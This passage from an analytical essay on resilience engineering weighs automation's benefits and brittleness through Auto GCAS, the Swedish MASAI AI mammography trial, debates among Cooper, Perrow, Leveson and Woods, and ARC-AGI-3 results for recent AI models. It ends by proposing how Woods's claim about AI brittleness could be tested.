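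The claim that automation changes work instead of removing it is weaker for automation that acts only in rare emergencies, such as Auto GCAS, than for automation that takes over a continuous task and leaves somebody to watch it. Auto GCAS gives the pilot almost nothing new to do in normal flight, and when it acts, it does something that an unconscious pilot couldn't have done. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows that it does create work for the technicians on the ground who maintain its components, but that burden is small compared with the lives saved.

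Resilience engineering usually describes people rescuing automation at the edge of its competence envelope. People have competence envelopes too, and here the system rescues a pilot who is far outside his because he has fainted.

### AI in Swedish breast screening

The Swedish MASAI trial tested AI in the routine task of reading mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast. In ordinary screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. This takes a lot of time, and most of the women are healthy.

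*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening or to screening with AI. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

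Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI support reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%, while the number of cancers they detected rose by 29%. If ordinary screening means two readings per woman, a 44% reduction leaves an average of 1.12, so about one woman in eight still had a second reading.

Finding more cancers isn't necessarily better, because some might never have caused harm. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next scheduled screening. HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it.

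Some headlines overstated this result. With about 53,000 women in each group, the rates amount to roughly 82 and 93 interval cancers, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The researchers set out to show that AI-supported screening was not worse by more than a set margin, and they succeeded. They did not show that it prevents 12% of interval cancers. Still, the results were about as good or better with little more than half the reading, which is a considerable achievement.

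The way the work was organised probably kept the AI within its envelope. The AI assessed the kind of image it was built for, in an established national programme. A radiologist also read every mammogram, so one person still had a chance to find a dangerous tumour that the AI had scored low.

The trial does not show what happens after years of such screening. A radiologist who knows that the AI has given a low score may search less carefully, as the Polish doctors may have done when their AI was off. The saved time may also go to other work. AJMC quotes Jessie Gommers, the lead author, as saying that radiologists could focus on other clinical tasks, which might shorten waiting times. That would help patients, but the law of stretched systems also predicts it. A hospital that reassigned all the saved hours would have few people left to read mammograms if the AI failed.

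### Accidents that never happened

These successes support an obvious objection to resilience engineering, that researchers who study accidents see automation's failures but not the accidents it prevented. Suppose an airline's automation prevents 50 crashes over twenty years and contributes to two. Investigators will write long reports on the two, which researchers will read for decades, but nobody will write about the 50 because nobody knows which flights would have crashed. Auto GCAS is unusual because the Air Force can often identify the aircraft it saved.

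A resilience engineer can reply that the same bias hides people's successes. If an airline's pilots correct the automation 500 times before anything serious happens, most of those corrections never appear in an accident report either, and the automation gets the credit for a good safety record. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't show that pilots make that many corrections, and nobody has counted the events that either side claims credit for.

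The experiments are less open to the objection. The nurse study, for example, found large benefits from good predictions as well as harm from misleading ones. To find out how often each occurs in practice, observers would have to follow a random sample of ordinary shifts or flights and record each time automation corrected a person or a person corrected automation. Such a record would also make Waymo's low crash rate easier to interpret.

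### Is Safety-II testable?

Hollnagel's answer to the bias towards accidents is Safety-II, the study of why work usually goes right. He contrasts it with Safety-I, his name for the conventional effort to find out what goes wrong and prevent it. Safety-II isn't limited to failures, but success is harder to define than an accident.

Cooper (2020), in *The Emperor has no clothes*, criticises Safety-II and related approaches that draw on resilience engineering. He objects that they define resilience in many ways and don't say what should replace injuries as a measure of safety. He cites a review of 472 publications on resilience engineering that, he says, reported no demonstrated effect on safety performance. A review of 46 works on safety management also found no quantitative studies of whether the approach was useful.

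Cooper also argues that if a company adopts Safety-II but continues its inspections, training and risk assessments, its results can't show which of them reduced injuries. He proposes comparing more than 30 companies that adopt the new ideas with similar companies that don't, over several years before and after the change.

Supporters haven't answered this part of the criticism. *Safety II professionals* (Provan, Woods and colleagues, 2019) discusses how resilience engineering could transform safety practice, but it is a review article, not a trial. The lack of evidence doesn't show that the ideas fail, but companies and regulators have adopted them without knowing whether they work.

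Some of Cooper's other arguments are weaker. He describes fishing captains who keep working in worsening weather as resilience engineering in action, and contrasts them with evidence that formal safety structures halve fatal accidents at sea. But a captain who does this uses up his capacity to respond, which is what Woods warns against. Cooper also argues that if companies report honestly, an absence of accidents suggests that they are doing the right things. The AWS outage counts against this, because the DNS automation could have a good record until the race condition occurred. Cooper isn't neutral either, since he praises behaviour-based safety, a rival approach on which he has published.

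His criticism also applies more to Safety-II as a way of managing companies than to resilience engineering's claims about automation. Some researchers have tested whether people notice bad advice or lose skills. But he is right that "resilience" is a vague term. It is useful only if its supporters can tell a resilient hospital from a brittle one before a crisis.

### Perrow's unavoidable accidents

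The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic than resilience engineers. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are complex, so their parts affect one another in ways nobody planned or can easily see. They are also tightly coupled, so trouble in one part spreads before anyone can stop it. A railway with two minutes between trains is more tightly coupled than one with an hour between them, because even a short delay to one train delays the next.

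Perrow warned that extra safety devices can cause new accidents by making such a system more complex. In the AWS outage, for example, the extra copies of the DNS Enactor made the race condition possible. The system was also tightly coupled, since leases on its machines began expiring within minutes.

Cooper writes that resilience engineers seem to accept Perrow's theory completely. They do agree with Perrow that surprises will keep happening, but they think people can often stop a surprise from becoming a disaster. Perrow thought some technologies, including nuclear power, were too dangerous to keep. Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, says comparing Perrow's theory with its rivals is traditional in the field. One rival is research on high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous operations with very few accidents.

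Aviation is the best evidence against Perrow's pessimism. He counted aircraft among the complex, tightly coupled systems, yet the fatal accident rate of fourth-generation aircraft is about 98% lower than that of the first generation. A supporter could answer that Perrow called accidents unavoidable, not frequent. On that reading, even one crash in a billion flights would fit the theory, so nobody could use it to decide whether an aircraft was safe enough to fly.

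Perrow's ideas are more useful as advice about design. If tight coupling makes failures spread, designers can add delays, limits and spare capacity. AWS's new limit on its load balancers is one example.

### Leveson's constraints

Leveson, who co-edited the field's first book, came to see Safety-II as "a giant step backward". She considers Safety-I a straw man. She writes that in 40 years of safety work she has never met an engineer who believed that people could foresee and prevent everything. Engineers have a phrase, "unknown unknowns", for the dangers they can't foresee.

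Her more important objection is that Safety-II relies too much on operators. She also wants resilience and flexibility, but argues that designers have to build them into the whole system. She says industries with many accidents have often relied on practices like Safety-II's and then blamed the operators when something went wrong.

Leveson's own theory treats safety as a control problem. Designers identify dangerous conditions, turn these into constraints, and make sure a machine, a person or an organisation can enforce each one. For MCAS, a constraint might be that the software must never move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counteract. The original software didn't meet this constraint, so both crews had to improvise. The redesigned software does meet it.

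A constraint can work even if nobody foresaw the cause of the danger. The limit on MCAS protects the aircraft whether the false command comes from a broken sensor, a software error or a damaged wire. Designers only have to foresee the dangerous result, so the objection that they can't impose constraints against dangers they haven't thought of is partly wrong.

Sometimes designers don't foresee even that, or two constraints conflict. A robotaxi company might require that its cars never enter a junction when unsure and never block an ambulance. In the San Francisco power cut, a car at a dark traffic light might have been unable to obey both constraints. Somebody then has to decide which one matters more, and designers can prepare by giving an operator the information and authority to decide.

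Leveson and Woods are therefore closer than her criticism of Hollnagel suggests. Her constraints can apply to managers and regulators as well as machines, and Woods wants designers to build in the capacity to adapt to surprises. They differ mainly in what to do first. Starting with constraints, as Leveson does, is better for known dangers. The 737 MAX, for example, had a greater need for software that compared its two sensors than for a more inventive crew. Woods's work is more useful for the situations that remain after designers have added the constraints they can think of.

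### Does more capable AI end brittleness?

In a lecture abstract, *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy*, Woods says he has warned since 1987 that brittleness hampers autonomous systems. He writes that others have played this down for decades, mistakenly expecting the next advance in AI, algorithms or control theory to solve the problem.

Woods's examples of continuing brittleness are the loss of the space shuttle Columbia and the failure of the Texas power system. Both show that complex systems can collapse, but neither was a failure of advanced AI, so they aren't evidence that better AI doesn't help. Woods also repeats his argument that every system has limits, but this doesn't show how far away those limits are or how suddenly a machine fails when it reaches them.

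A test called ARC-AGI-3 provides more direct evidence of how AI models handle unfamiliar situations. A model has to play simple turn-based games without instructions, finding out by experiment what the controls do and what the goal is. The games require no special knowledge, and people can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%, according to the foundation's paper as revised in April. Two later models scored 0.43% and 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

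In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. This harness is software that connects every model to the games in the same way and lets it keep only the notes it chooses to write. With another harness, which also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves, Astra scored 99.9%. In a run with that second harness, it needed fewer moves than the typical human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage in learning from few moves, and admits it was wrong.

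The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is right that the surrounding software explains the gap between the two September scores. That software can't explain the rise from 0.50% to 62.7%, which is a large improvement in handling unfamiliar rules. The rise counts against the claim that AI can cope only with situations its designers prepared it for.

The improvement may partly reflect familiarity with the test. Each game is new, but developers know what kind of game to expect, and OpenAI says it studied ARC Prize's analysis of an earlier model's weaknesses while working on its scores. The same model also lost more than a third of its score when the harness, the software around it, handled its memory differently. A company that tested Astra with one harness and used it with another could therefore badly misjudge its competence envelope.

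### What the games leave out

The games differ from live operations in ways that matter for brittleness. ARC Prize itself points out that they are deterministic, so the same move always has the same effect, and that their goals are fixed. A player can therefore try a move and rely on the result. An engineer who restarts a server during an outage may get a different result the second time, because customers and other programs have acted in the meantime.

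A turn-based game also stays the same while the player thinks. In October 2025, AWS's lease manager became more overloaded with every failed attempt to renew a lease, so an AI that thought carefully for ten minutes would have returned to a worse problem. Mistakes do less harm in a game than on a live system, where a bad command can delete customers' data. The player also doesn't have to decide whose service to restore first, or whether to wake a colleague who may know more.

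The games therefore test one part of graceful extensibility, working out how something unfamiliar behaves. They don't test whether a system can detect that it is running out of capacity, get help in time or give up a less important goal. A model could excel at the games and still be poor at these other tasks.

### What would refute Woods's claim

A testable version of Woods's claim would be that more capable AI systems still fail suddenly beyond their envelopes, and that their owners still overestimate those envelopes. Suppose a system completes 95% of its ordinary jobs and 40% of surprising ones. A successor that completes 99% of the ordinary jobs but still 40% of the surprising ones is more capable and just as brittle. A successor that completes 90% of the surprising jobs is much less brittle.

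To test this, a company could run several generations of AI on the same realistic work, such as managing a copy of a cloud service under live traffic. Outsiders would choose the surprises and keep them secret from the developers and operators. The owners would state beforehand what they expected each system to handle. Researchers would record every time a person stepped in, so that the AI wasn't credited with repairs a person made.

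Woods's claim would be wrong if newer systems lost less and less performance in unexpected situations, warned people before reaching their limits, and stayed within the limits their owners had predicted. One good result wouldn't be enough to show this, because the outsiders might have chosen easy situations. But if the pattern held across several generations and different kinds of work, Woods would have to accept that advances in AI were solving the problem. If ordinary performance kept improving while the sudden failures continued, he would have much better evidence than the examples in his abstract.
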